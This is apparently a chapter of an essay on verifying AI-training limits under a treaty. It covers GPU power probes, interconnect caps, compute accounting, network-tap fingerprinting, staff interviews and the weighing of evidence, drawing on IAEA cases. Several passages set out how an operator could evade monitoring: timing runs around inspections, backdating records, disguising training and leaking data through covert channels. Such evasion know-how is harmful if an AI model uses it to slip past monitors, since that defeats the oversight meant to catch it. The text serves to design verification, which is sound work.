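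She could bring her own instrument instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in processor activity while the chip adjusted the model's weights, a step that depends mostly on how fast the memory can move data. Inference does not produce the same drop.

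The probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but someone has to open the server to fit it, and Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the regulator would probably have to stay on site. The owner may also have a fair reason to object. Other researchers have used similar measurements to work out an AI model's structure and even recover its weights, so a probe that detects training could also help someone steal trade secrets. The owner would probably find slow readings of power and temperature easier to accept.

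Both studies depend on examples of training, which the verifier has to collect in advance. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded an H200's supply current only while it did the work its operator had declared, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. He then set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training that he mixed into the answering of questions, usually within about three seconds, and went off wrongly once in 8.8 hours of declared work.

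An alarm of this kind means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during work unrelated to AI. It also raised an alarm when the chip did all the calculations of training but discarded the results, so that no model changed. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in IAEA inspections, which inspectors must investigate and which may have an innocent explanation.

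Kimpson's method could work in a newly discovered hall if the owner cooperates to some extent. Inspectors would ask for a list of everything the hall runs, record each job while they watched, and leave the probes in place. The list has to be complete. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recordings, the alarm went off almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. The recordings also have to cover several days. When they covered only a few minutes of one day, the check rejected 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested one chip running one very small model, and a commercial datacenter would have a far longer list of jobs.

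Power readings might also help determine how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation possible under a given power record. Kimpson, who also worked on that study, reports that the limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can rerun the declared jobs and measure their power use.

### Limiting the links between chips

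A treaty could also restrict the traffic that training depends on. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher at MIRI, built a prototype of the interconnect limit that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed software that measured the data passing between them. They set the limit at one megabyte a second.

Training generated two to three gigabytes a second of traffic between the servers for each of two models of different designs, more than 2,000 times the limit. Answering questions in text used about ten kilobytes a second, a hundredth of the limit. Among the lawful jobs, generating an image every two seconds came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Generating short videos used less because each video takes so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a published method, designed for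 training over slow connections, that cuts traffic about a hundredfold. The traffic still exceeded the limit every time the servers exchanged their results.

The prototype mostly measured traffic and raised alarms rather than limiting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that a hard cap of one megabyte a second would keep a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time, and they suggest that sensible limits might slow training a hundredfold, but they publish no measured slowdown. The arithmetic supports them for ordinary training, since the data that the two servers exchanged in one second would take more than half an hour to send at the capped speed.

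The cap would also obstruct some lawful work. A server has to load the model before it can answer questions, and this step exceeded the cap in the prototype. Loading a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 at one megabyte a second would take more than two weeks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on. A busy image service might also need a higher cap, since half a request a second already used most of it.

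A cap's effect depends on the size of the groups, because it doesn't slow training within a group. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group has 128 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months, but 10^26 would take more than 60 years. The cap is therefore a strong barrier to the largest runs but a weak one to runs that break limits as low as those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

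A cap imposed on an undeclared hall can only affect what the chips do afterward. The verifier could demand one as a condition for letting the hall stay open, and the prototype's software could be running within weeks. But that software currently runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to falsify. To prevent that, a state that had already hidden the hall would have to accept hardware that the verifier supplied and sealed.

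### Reinforcement learning and shared sites

All these methods look for training in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task. The model makes these attempts by running inference, so a meter would show this part of training as inference.

Published measurements of how long this part takes vary widely:

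- *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating attempts took 84% of the time for a model learning to write code and 91% for one learning mathematics. With a longer limit on the answers, it took more than 95%.
- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81% and 87% for two models in the main stage of their training. In a short earlier stage, adjusting the weights took longer than generating for the larger model.
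- Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning.

Answer length accounts for some of the spread, and the systems also differed in model size and in how they divided the work.

The length of the recording also matters. For the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical training step took about eight minutes for one and fifteen for the other, of which generation took about six and thirteen. A five-second recording at a random moment would probably fall in the generation phase, and a classifier could correctly label it as inference while missing the training run. An instrument that recorded for a full step would have a good chance of capturing the weight update too. But if the updates happen in another building, the instrument may never record one.

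Reinforcement learning can also lead a verifier to underestimate the size of a run. If generation takes 90% of the chip-time and the treaty counts it towards the limit, a verifier who adds up only the periods that look like training will find about a tenth of the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights, and leave both for later research.

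Ordinary sites run a mix of jobs, and a meter on the whole site measures their total power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated sites where a single large job used 90% of the power for AI work and several small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest. A real site might divide its chips more evenly. If a treaty allows approved training below a threshold, the power patterns of lawful and forbidden runs will appear in the same record, and the meter alone will not show which is which or how large either is.

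Probes on individual servers can distinguish jobs that run side by side, and a verifier doesn't need one on every server. If a run occupies a tenth of the servers and stays on the same ones, probes on 20 randomly chosen servers would miss it about 12% of the time, and probes on 50 would miss it about 0.5% of the time. The verifier would have to choose the servers herself, as inspectors in a chemical plant choose which buildings to enter.

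An operator who knows how the instruments work can also try to disguise training as something else. In the published tests, some attempts succeeded part of the time, but they usually slowed training or made the model learn less well.

### Only while the instrument is there

If the instruments detect training in progress, the case against an undeclared hall becomes much stronger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any run there above 10^22 FLOP is a breach, and even 6,900 H100s would reach that in about an hour. If inspectors had counted the chips, and probes on a random sample of servers all recorded the same training rhythm for an afternoon, they would have good evidence that training was taking place and a reasonable estimate of its size, neither of which a satellite picture could provide.

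An inspection of 84 hours covers about 12% of a month. A ten-hour run at a random time that month would overlap with the inspection about one time in eight, but an operator with several days' notice could schedule the run to avoid it. If the probes record nothing but inference for 84 hours, the verifier has learned only how the hall was used while inspectors were there.

Permanent instruments would close this gap from the day someone installs them. Sealed meters on the power supply and probes on a changing sample of servers could monitor the hall for months, which is roughly what MIRI's draft treaty intends for declared datacenters. Unlike the buried pipes at al-Kibar, the current that flowed through a chip cannot be examined later unless somebody recorded it, so for the hall's earlier work the verifier has to rely on whatever records the operator kept.

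## Check the records of what the chips have done

Inspectors could still collect uranium dust at al-Kibar nine months after the bombing. But the memory on an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so the only evidence of a finished training run is in files the operator controls and in the memories of people the operator employs. The files include logs of which job ran on which chips, saved copies of the weights, and bills.

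A verifier who wants to know what the hall did last month therefore has to start with the operator's own account and test it. The main method that researchers have proposed is compute accounting, which means checking that the known jobs of a datacenter use up so many of its chip-hours that no forbidden run could fit in the rest. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.)

### How the accounting works

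Baker and colleagues describe several versions of compute accounting, which share four basic steps:

1. Inspectors count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period.
2. The operator lists every job the chips did, with its software, data and results.
3. The verifier picks parts of those jobs at random and runs them again on equipment that both sides trust.
4. She adds up the chip-hours that the jobs explain and asks whether a forbidden run could fit in the remainder.

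If inspectors miscount the chips, their later checks become less reliable. If the operator of a hall with 69,000 H100s kept another 690 in a room the inspectors missed, those chips could perform more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a building's design for hidden rooms, preferably during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Re-running works differently for each kind of job. For a training run, the verifier re-runs the training from one checkpoint and sees whether she arrives at the next. For a chatbot, she gives the model a random sample of its users' questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. She can treat a weather simulation like a training run, because it also saves its state at intervals. Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest to check, because anyone can verify its results without repeating the work.

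The operator won't want to hand over its weights and its customers' questions, and the verifier can't rely on the operator's machines. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, which can take in a great deal of data. The operator controls everything that leaves the room, which is little more than a verdict.

### How much the operator has to explain

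Suppose inspectors ask for an account of the past 180 days at the hall with 69,000 H100s. The hall had about 298 million chip-hours available in that time. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 23.5% of the total. If the operator can explain more than 76.5% of the chip-hours, the remainder is too small for such a run. Ruling out smaller runs requires accounting for more of the chip-hours.

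| Size of the hidden run (FLOP) | Chip-hours it needs | Share of the total | Share the operator must explain | Random checks for a 90% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | 23.5% | more than 76.5% | 9 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 2.4% | more than 97.6% | 97 |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 0.24% | more than 99.76% | 980 |
| 10^22 | 7,000 | 0.0024% | more than 99.998% | 98,000 |

The last row matters because, at an undeclared site, any run above 10^22 FLOP would breach the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

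The right-hand column shows how many chip-hours the verifier would have to pick at random to have a 90% chance of including at least one from the hidden run. If the run used 23.5% of the hours, each pick has a 76.5% chance of missing it, and the chance that nine picks all miss is 0.765^9, or about 9%. These figures hold only if she recognises every hidden hour she picks. If she recognised only half of them, she would need about twice as many picks.

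The checks can require little computing, since re-running a thousand chip-hours would take about three-millionths of the hall's computing over the period. They require more when the work selected for checking is part of a large training job. The chips in such a job depend on one another's results, so the check may have to repeat a whole segment that occupied thousands of chips.

Using the chips more efficiently makes the verifier's task harder because the same run needs fewer chip-hours. If the chips ran at 50% of full speed instead of 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 56 million chip-hours, or about 19% of the total. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut that share to about 12% if the treaty counted each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

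Better training methods have a larger effect over time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^24 after three years. That would use less than 1% of the hall's chip-hours over 180 days. The treaty's FLOP limit would be the same, but a much smaller gap in the accounts could hide an equally capable model.

A longer period also makes a run harder to find. Over two years at the same hall, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use only 0.6% of the chip-hours. The operator of a site that has been hidden for longer therefore has to account for a larger share of its chip-hours.

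### Why honest accounts have gaps

The figures in the table may require more precision than the measurements allow. No simple instrument measures how much useful computation a chip has done. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of full speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. They consider three ways to estimate how many hours a declared job accounts for.

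The first is to assume that the operator ran every job about as efficiently as anyone could, and to credit only the hours that this would take. An operator then gains nothing by using slow work to account for extra hours, but an honest operator may be unable to account for all of its hours. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% of full speed and the operator managed 40%. She would credit only 80% of the hours, and the remaining 20% would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators to reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

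The second method estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, but the relationship varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the hardware. During training, chips also repeat some calculations because that is quicker than fetching the earlier results from memory, so the verifier has to decide how much repetition to allow. The third method compares each hour's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. Kimpson's alarm for undeclared work does something similar on a single chip.

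Even small errors matter at the lower limits. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day. That variation is nearly as large as the 2.4% of chip-hours that a run of 10^25 FLOP would take at the example hall, and several times the share that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to oversee the use of thousands of chips for months, and they expect estimates made from outside the chips to leave a small fraction of the computing unexplained. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Their scheme therefore suits a treaty with a limit of around 10^25 or higher much better than one with the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

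Re-running introduces errors of its own. Chips round their results, and many add numbers in an order that varies slightly between runs, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay about checking that chips do only inference, puts this error at about 1% of outputs in existing prototypes. If 1% of accurately recorded hours failed the check for this reason, 1,000 checks at the example hall would produce about ten false alarms. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would add only two or three real failures.

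Engineers could remove most of this variation from inference. Baker and colleagues would require the operator to save the model's random numbers, rerun questions in the same groups, and calculate with whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

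A false record may also pass the check. The verifier has to establish both that the job gives the claimed result and that the operator could not, in practice, have produced the record without doing the work. Researchers have tested some safeguards for training records, such as making the operator start from random weights that it did not choose and use the training text in a random order. They have run few experiments, and the random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the training material doesn't exist before training starts.

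### Fingerprints of the traffic

A successful re-run shows that a job produces the claimed result, but not that the chips did the job on a particular day, because an operator with enough time could prepare the record later. The verifier needs a way to lock the record when the work happens.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, on every cable between a datacenter and the outside world. Each tap would calculate a hash of the data, which is a short code that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the data would almost certainly change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.

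The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the readable data. Months later, the verifier could choose some fingerprints and demand the data behind them. The operator would send that data to a sealed cluster, which would check it against the fingerprints and re-run the work. If the operator had altered its files in the meantime, they would no longer match the fingerprints.

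Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter made of fused glass fibres, simple enough for both sides to inspect, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The operator can calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Someone could also hide messages in the timing of the data or in unused parts of its addressing information, so the device releases the data on a fixed schedule and overwrites those parts with random numbers. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can control them.

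The taps make it difficult to get the results of hidden computation out unnoticed, though they don't directly stop the computation. A secret model that can't leave the building is much less useful. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the small variations in a chatbot's answers could still carry hidden data. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity, this could move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. They expect that making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

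The design also relies on someone guarding the building against every other way of getting data out. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Baker and colleagues consider taps deeper inside the cluster, on the links between servers or between chips. These could record the training traffic, but one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. The fastest links are the hardest to tap because chipmakers would have to redesign those links.

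### Whether a total is enough

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a larger system that includes the taps, fingerprints everything, and audits random samples. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP in a training run or the share of computing that goes to training, are not enough to expose secret AI development.

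The argument is strongest for rules about the content of AI work. Cankaya suggests that rival states might agree to require developers to keep their models' written reasoning understandable to people, report every version of a model, run only approved models, and never use them for fraud or covert propaganda. An operator could break all of these rules without changing its total FLOP. Cankaya would therefore collect enough evidence to identify each pass through a model, so that auditors could check it against whatever rules the states adopt.

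A site's total FLOP has a similar weakness, even for checking a limit on FLOP. Suppose the hall used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training. That could be ten models of 9 × 10^23 each, which Scher and colleagues' draft would allow with approval, or one model at nine times the limit. To tell them apart, the verifier needs to know which weights each job started from and which it produced. The total can still help rule out a forbidden run, because a site can't have hidden one in its unexplained hours if those hours are too few to fit it.

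Auditors can use fingerprints to check old jobs only while the operator keeps the underlying data. During that time they can recheck a job with better software, so a cheat has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' questions costs about 0.01% as much as answering them. The main objection to storing them is privacy. Some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no records of their questions, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for perhaps only a few days, too short a time for a verifier to audit 180 days of work.

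### The people who worked there

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others in a six-layer scheme. Ideally, each layer could expose a violation on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide one. The table lists the layers and how each applies to a hall the verifier has just found.

| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Use for the months before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | signed records of each job | only if the chips kept such records from the start |
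| Network taps | samples or fingerprints of traffic | none |
| Power sensors and re-running | total computing, to compare with the declared jobs | re-running only, if the operator kept the files |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | yes |
| Interviews | contradictions between staff accounts | yes |
| National intelligence | informants, intercepted messages, computer intrusions | yes, but other states may be unable to check it |

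People are the most useful source on past activity because they can describe what happened before any instrument was installed. Large AI projects involve many of them. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret hall would also need builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants. A technician who replaced failed chips might not know what the hall was training but could probably say whether most of its chips had worked on one job for a month.

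A state can watch its employees and punish those who talk, so Baker and colleagues propose making contact with inspectors routine. The operator would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit couldn't reveal an informant. Staff could read what the operator had declared about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervised, and say whether it was true. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand what the interviews could cover.

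Treaties could also offer informants asylum and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips help collect, and reported awards of about $600 million in 2023. Rewards may attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

All this is less reliable against a government that uses a few carefully chosen people and watches them closely. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the human layers are. They also note that AI could reduce the number of engineers a project needs, leaving fewer possible witnesses.

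### What could be ready soon

Cankaya, one of the optimists, aims in the MIRI draft for a system that engineers can add to existing datacenters in weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. But an exchange wants accurate records, while the owner of a datacenter monitored under a treaty might want to defeat the devices. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for specialists to correct and leaves open how to install the taps securely.

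Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think determined states could probably get round all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that the human layers could start much sooner. Security features in the chips are the furthest from ready. Manufacturers already sell chips with some of them, but researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. A hardware flaw can't always be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

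*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates what engineers could build securely with a year's notice. Removing the fast cables between racks and limiting the remaining traffic are feasible. Re-running outputs is probably feasible, and so is proving that the declared work fills the chips, though that has many practical problems. Wiping the chips' memory regularly, so that a secret model can't accumulate there, may be impractical.

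The essay concludes that any one of three measures would probably slow training substantially: accounting for more than 95% of the computing, wiping the memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% could carry hidden data. It originally said that no known prototype met any of these standards, but a later note calls the measures feasible at short notice and predicts prototypes of some within a few months.

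At the example hall, accounting for 95% of the computing would leave about 15 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This check would rule out the largest runs but could miss one at 20 times the MIRI draft's limit. The essay uses 95% because a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips elsewhere, so closer accounting at known sites would gain little. That threshold is reasonable for slowing a country's AI development but too loose for deciding whether one hall broke a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

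### The months before discovery

The new equipment could not have fingerprinted work done in a hall that nobody knew about, but an operator with nothing to hide could still offer inspectors many other records. Its scheduling software would normally have logged each job, and its customers would have their own invoices and perhaps copies of their questions. Inspectors could compare the customers' records with the operator's, which would be hard to fake if there were many independent customers. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the accounts and asking whether the claimed work makes sense for the organisation. They would be suspicious, for example, if a major AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

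Even good records will have gaps. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example hall would have had about 6,000 interruptions in 180 days, and some of its logs would probably be incomplete.

Complete records are also weaker evidence if no fingerprints were taken at the time. The operator could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 700,000 chip-hours, by doing that much genuine inference later and backdating the records. This would take the hall only about ten hours. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP this way would take six weeks, so a verifier who got inside quickly could rely on the records more for ruling out very large runs than small ones.

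Proof of a forbidden run would more likely come from files that the operator did not mean to hand over, such as files an informant copied or a disk police seized. A series of checkpoints would be especially useful, because the verifier could re-run the training between them and confirm that each came from the one before. She could also estimate the size of the run from the number of weights and the amount of training text. Training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token. If the files described a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the run would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

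A model file alone proves much less. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, and a state could have trained its own model at another site or before the treaty took effect. Inspectors would need files that show where and when the training run took place. Logs that listed the chips' serial numbers would help if inspectors found the same chips in the hall. The American analysts did something similar when they matched the windows and ducts in the photographs from al-Kibar to satellite pictures of the building.

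Inspectors could test a witness's account in the same way. If an engineer said that the whole hall had trained one model from March to May, inspectors could question other staff separately about the same weeks, look for large orders of storage, and check satellite images to see whether the cooling fans were turning. If the fans had stood still all April, the engineer would be wrong about at least the dates.

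## Weigh the evidence and decide whether to accuse

By now the verifier may have satellite pictures, a few days of power readings, an incomplete set of logs and an engineer's account. None of them alone proves that the hall trained a forbidden model. She needs a way to combine them, and she has to decide how sure she must be before accusing anyone.

### How much each piece of evidence adds

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The verifier multiplies the odds of guilt before she saw the evidence by this ratio to get the new odds.

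In an invented example, inspectors know of 500 undeclared AI halls, 10 of which were used to break a ban on large training runs. The other 490 run military software, serve customers or belong to owners who misread the reporting rules. The chance that a hall picked at random was used to break the ban is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49.

Learning the hall's size doesn't change the odds of guilt if guilty and lawful halls are equally likely to be large. For example, if 60% of each group have more than 100 megawatts of cooling, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49.

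Suppose inspectors have a test that flags 98% of the halls that broke the ban and 2% of those that didn't. Even with this likelihood ratio of 49, a flagged hall has only a 50% chance of being guilty, because the test would flag about ten guilty halls and about ten of the 490 lawful ones. The best classifiers that read chip telemetry come close to these error rates for training in progress, but nobody has a comparable test for training that ended months ago.

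Repeating the same test may not help, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time could cause another. The verifier needs evidence that could not be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an engineer reports a forbidden run at a flagged hall, and such a report is ten times as likely if the run happened as if it did not. The odds that the run happened then rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

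Waiting for the second piece of evidence means missing some guilty halls. If half of the guilty halls and 5% of the lawful ones produced such a report, the verifier would accuse about five guilty halls, miss about five others, and, half the time, accuse one innocent hall.

These probabilities also depend on how many of the 500 halls are used for prohibited training, which a real verifier wouldn't know. The table repeats the calculation for three possible numbers.

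| Guilty halls among the 500 | Flagged by the test | Flagged, with independent evidence ten times likelier under guilt | Not tested, but with evidence 1,000 times likelier under guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 84% | 98% | 99% |

A treaty that deterred cheating would move the verifier closer to the top row, where most alarms are false. She could estimate the true number of violations by inspecting some halls at random. Chip records would help a little by limiting how many very large hidden halls there could be. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Those would fill at most ten halls of 100,000 chips each.

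The right-hand column describes evidence like the interior photographs of al-Kibar. If photographs of that kind were 1,000 times more likely to turn up for a reactor than for any other building, they would by themselves raise the probability that an unexplained building is a reactor from 2% to 95%. The American analysts started with a probability well above 2% because they already knew about the dealings with North Korea, so the photographs settled what the building was.

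A ratio of 1,000 requires forged or mislabelled photographs to be very rare. If they were ten times as common, the ratio would fall to about 100 and the probability to 67%, so the analysts had good reason to match windows and ducts to the satellite pictures. Even authentic photographs of the inside of a datacenter would have a ratio close to 1 on the question of forbidden training.

### Evidence that depends on other evidence

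Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The American attack on the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan shows how hard independence can be to judge.

In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, saying that a soil sample from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX nerve agent. Two years later, after the CIA had disciplined staff for the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Bill Clinton asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted the answer for his national security adviser in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*. They defended the strike but said that the case ultimately rested on "incomplete, but persuasive" information.

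The pieces of evidence against the factory were less independent than they seemed. The soil sample pointed to nerve agent, and American intelligence agencies judged that the factory belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw the country's chemical weapons programmes and had received money from Osama bin Laden. But the draft explains that the agencies had inferred the factory's connection to the corporation partly from the soil sample. If the sample was wrong, much of the evidence for the connection was wrong too.

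If an analyst gave the sample a ratio of 20 and the connection a ratio of 10, multiplying them would give 200 and raise an initial probability of 2% to 80%. But if the connection added almost no information beyond the sample, the combined ratio should be little more than 20, and the probability would be about 29%.

The sample itself was open to doubt. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that European laboratories commissioned by the factory's owner, Salah Idris, found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA, in samples from the ruins. In Sudanese soil, less than 2% of added EMPTA remained after five days, but EMPA probably lasts for years. A similar breakdown product was still detectable in a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack with the nerve agent sarin.

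The absence of EMPA counts against the American claim, though Idris had an obvious interest in the result. The American sample could have settled the matter if outside laboratories had been able to test it, but the government released almost no details. Clarke and McCarthy also listed later reports linking Idris to bin Laden, but acknowledged that when the United States attacked, it hadn't known Idris owned the factory.

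A verifier of an AI treaty could make a similar mistake by treating power readings from a meter at the fence and a probe on a server as independent evidence, when a lawful job that processes documents in equal batches could make both misleading. An informant may also turn out to be the source of a foreign intelligence report. Chip records and whistleblowers are a better pair because they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Baker and colleagues add that both could still work if a state spread its training over many small clusters.

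### How sure the verifier has to be

The certainty needed to accuse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability of guilt, and suppose a false accusation does *k* times as much harm as a missed violation. The expected harm of accusing is *k*(1 − *p*), and the expected harm of staying silent is *p*. Accusing does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

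Asking a state to explain a building does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is a hundredth of the harm of missing a violation, a 1% probability of a violation is enough to justify asking, and any of the 500 halls in the example would qualify. If a wrong formal finding of guilt would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the finding needs a probability of 90%, which the flagged hall with the engineer's report just passes. An attack that would do 99 times as much harm if wrong needs 99%, and the same hall falls well short.

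No instrument can determine the value of *k*. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates this with the 1963 test-ban talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. If 20 tremors a year had been ambiguous, three random inspections would have given a 15% chance of checking any one of them, and seven a 35% chance. Daley regards both three and seven as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

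Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be difficult and that the consequences of being caught would be severe. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither could show from the science alone how much risk was acceptable. The governments eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Daley expects a similar dispute over limits on AI training, where opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify an AI treaty.

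### What the IAEA accepted as enough

When the IAEA called the building at al-Kibar "very likely" a reactor in 2011, it explained its standard in a footnote. It said that absolute proof that a state has or hasn't complied is impossible, so it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has. The agency says it has held this view since the early years of inspections under the NPT.

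Many governments thought "very likely" was too weak. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* (Crail) reports that 17 of the Board of Governors' 35 members voted for the finding, 6 voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent. A diplomat from one of the abstaining countries called the legal basis "fragile", and some of those countries also disliked the agency's reliance on intelligence from other governments. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that the agency had told doubtful members that its technical experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added "very likely".

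Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, went further than the diplomats. He thought it highly uncertain that the building had held a reactor, and doubted that the Board had adequate grounds for its finding. In Arms Control Wonk's *After GOV/40* (2011), Hibbs mentioned one reason for doubt, which was that the building seemed perhaps 40% smaller than the North Korean one it supposedly copied, though the IAEA had allowed for a large part below ground. Hibbs called the agency's conclusion a judgment call.

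The fuel that inspectors found in 2026 makes Jenkins's doubt about the reactor hard to sustain. The agency's inference was sound, but one correct finding is poor evidence of how often "very likely" findings will be right. An AI verifier would have even less evidence of how reliable its findings are, because nobody has yet tested a finding about secret training against what a state later admitted.

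Some legal critics object to the question the IAEA asks, as well as to the strength of its answers. In Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), the legal scholar Dan Joyner argues that Iran's safeguards agreement lets the agency check only that Iran has not diverted declared material to weapons. The agency had also assessed whether Iran had undeclared nuclear activities and whether all its nuclear material was in peaceful use, citing a 1995 Board meeting as authority. Joyner read the minutes and found that the passage it relied on was the chairman's own summary, which several members criticised and the Board never voted on.

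A reply in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* says that the IAEA's standard of proof for reporting a state to the Security Council is fairly low, because the agreement allows a report if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It adds that secret work in Iraq, Libya and Iran had taught the agency that visiting declared sites alone could not cover all nuclear material.

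The reply is stronger on practical grounds, since a verifier who could judge only declared sites would have had nothing to report about al-Kibar. But Joyner's complaint is a good reason to write the standard into an AI treaty. The treaty could state that the verifier may judge undeclared halls, how sure she must be, and whether her inability to check something counts as a breach.

Hibbs warns that a strict definition of non-compliance could show cheats exactly how far they can go, and might prevent a finding in an unusual case. But with a loose definition, governments may vote for political reasons, which he thinks happened over Syria.

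### An estimate, a finding and an attack

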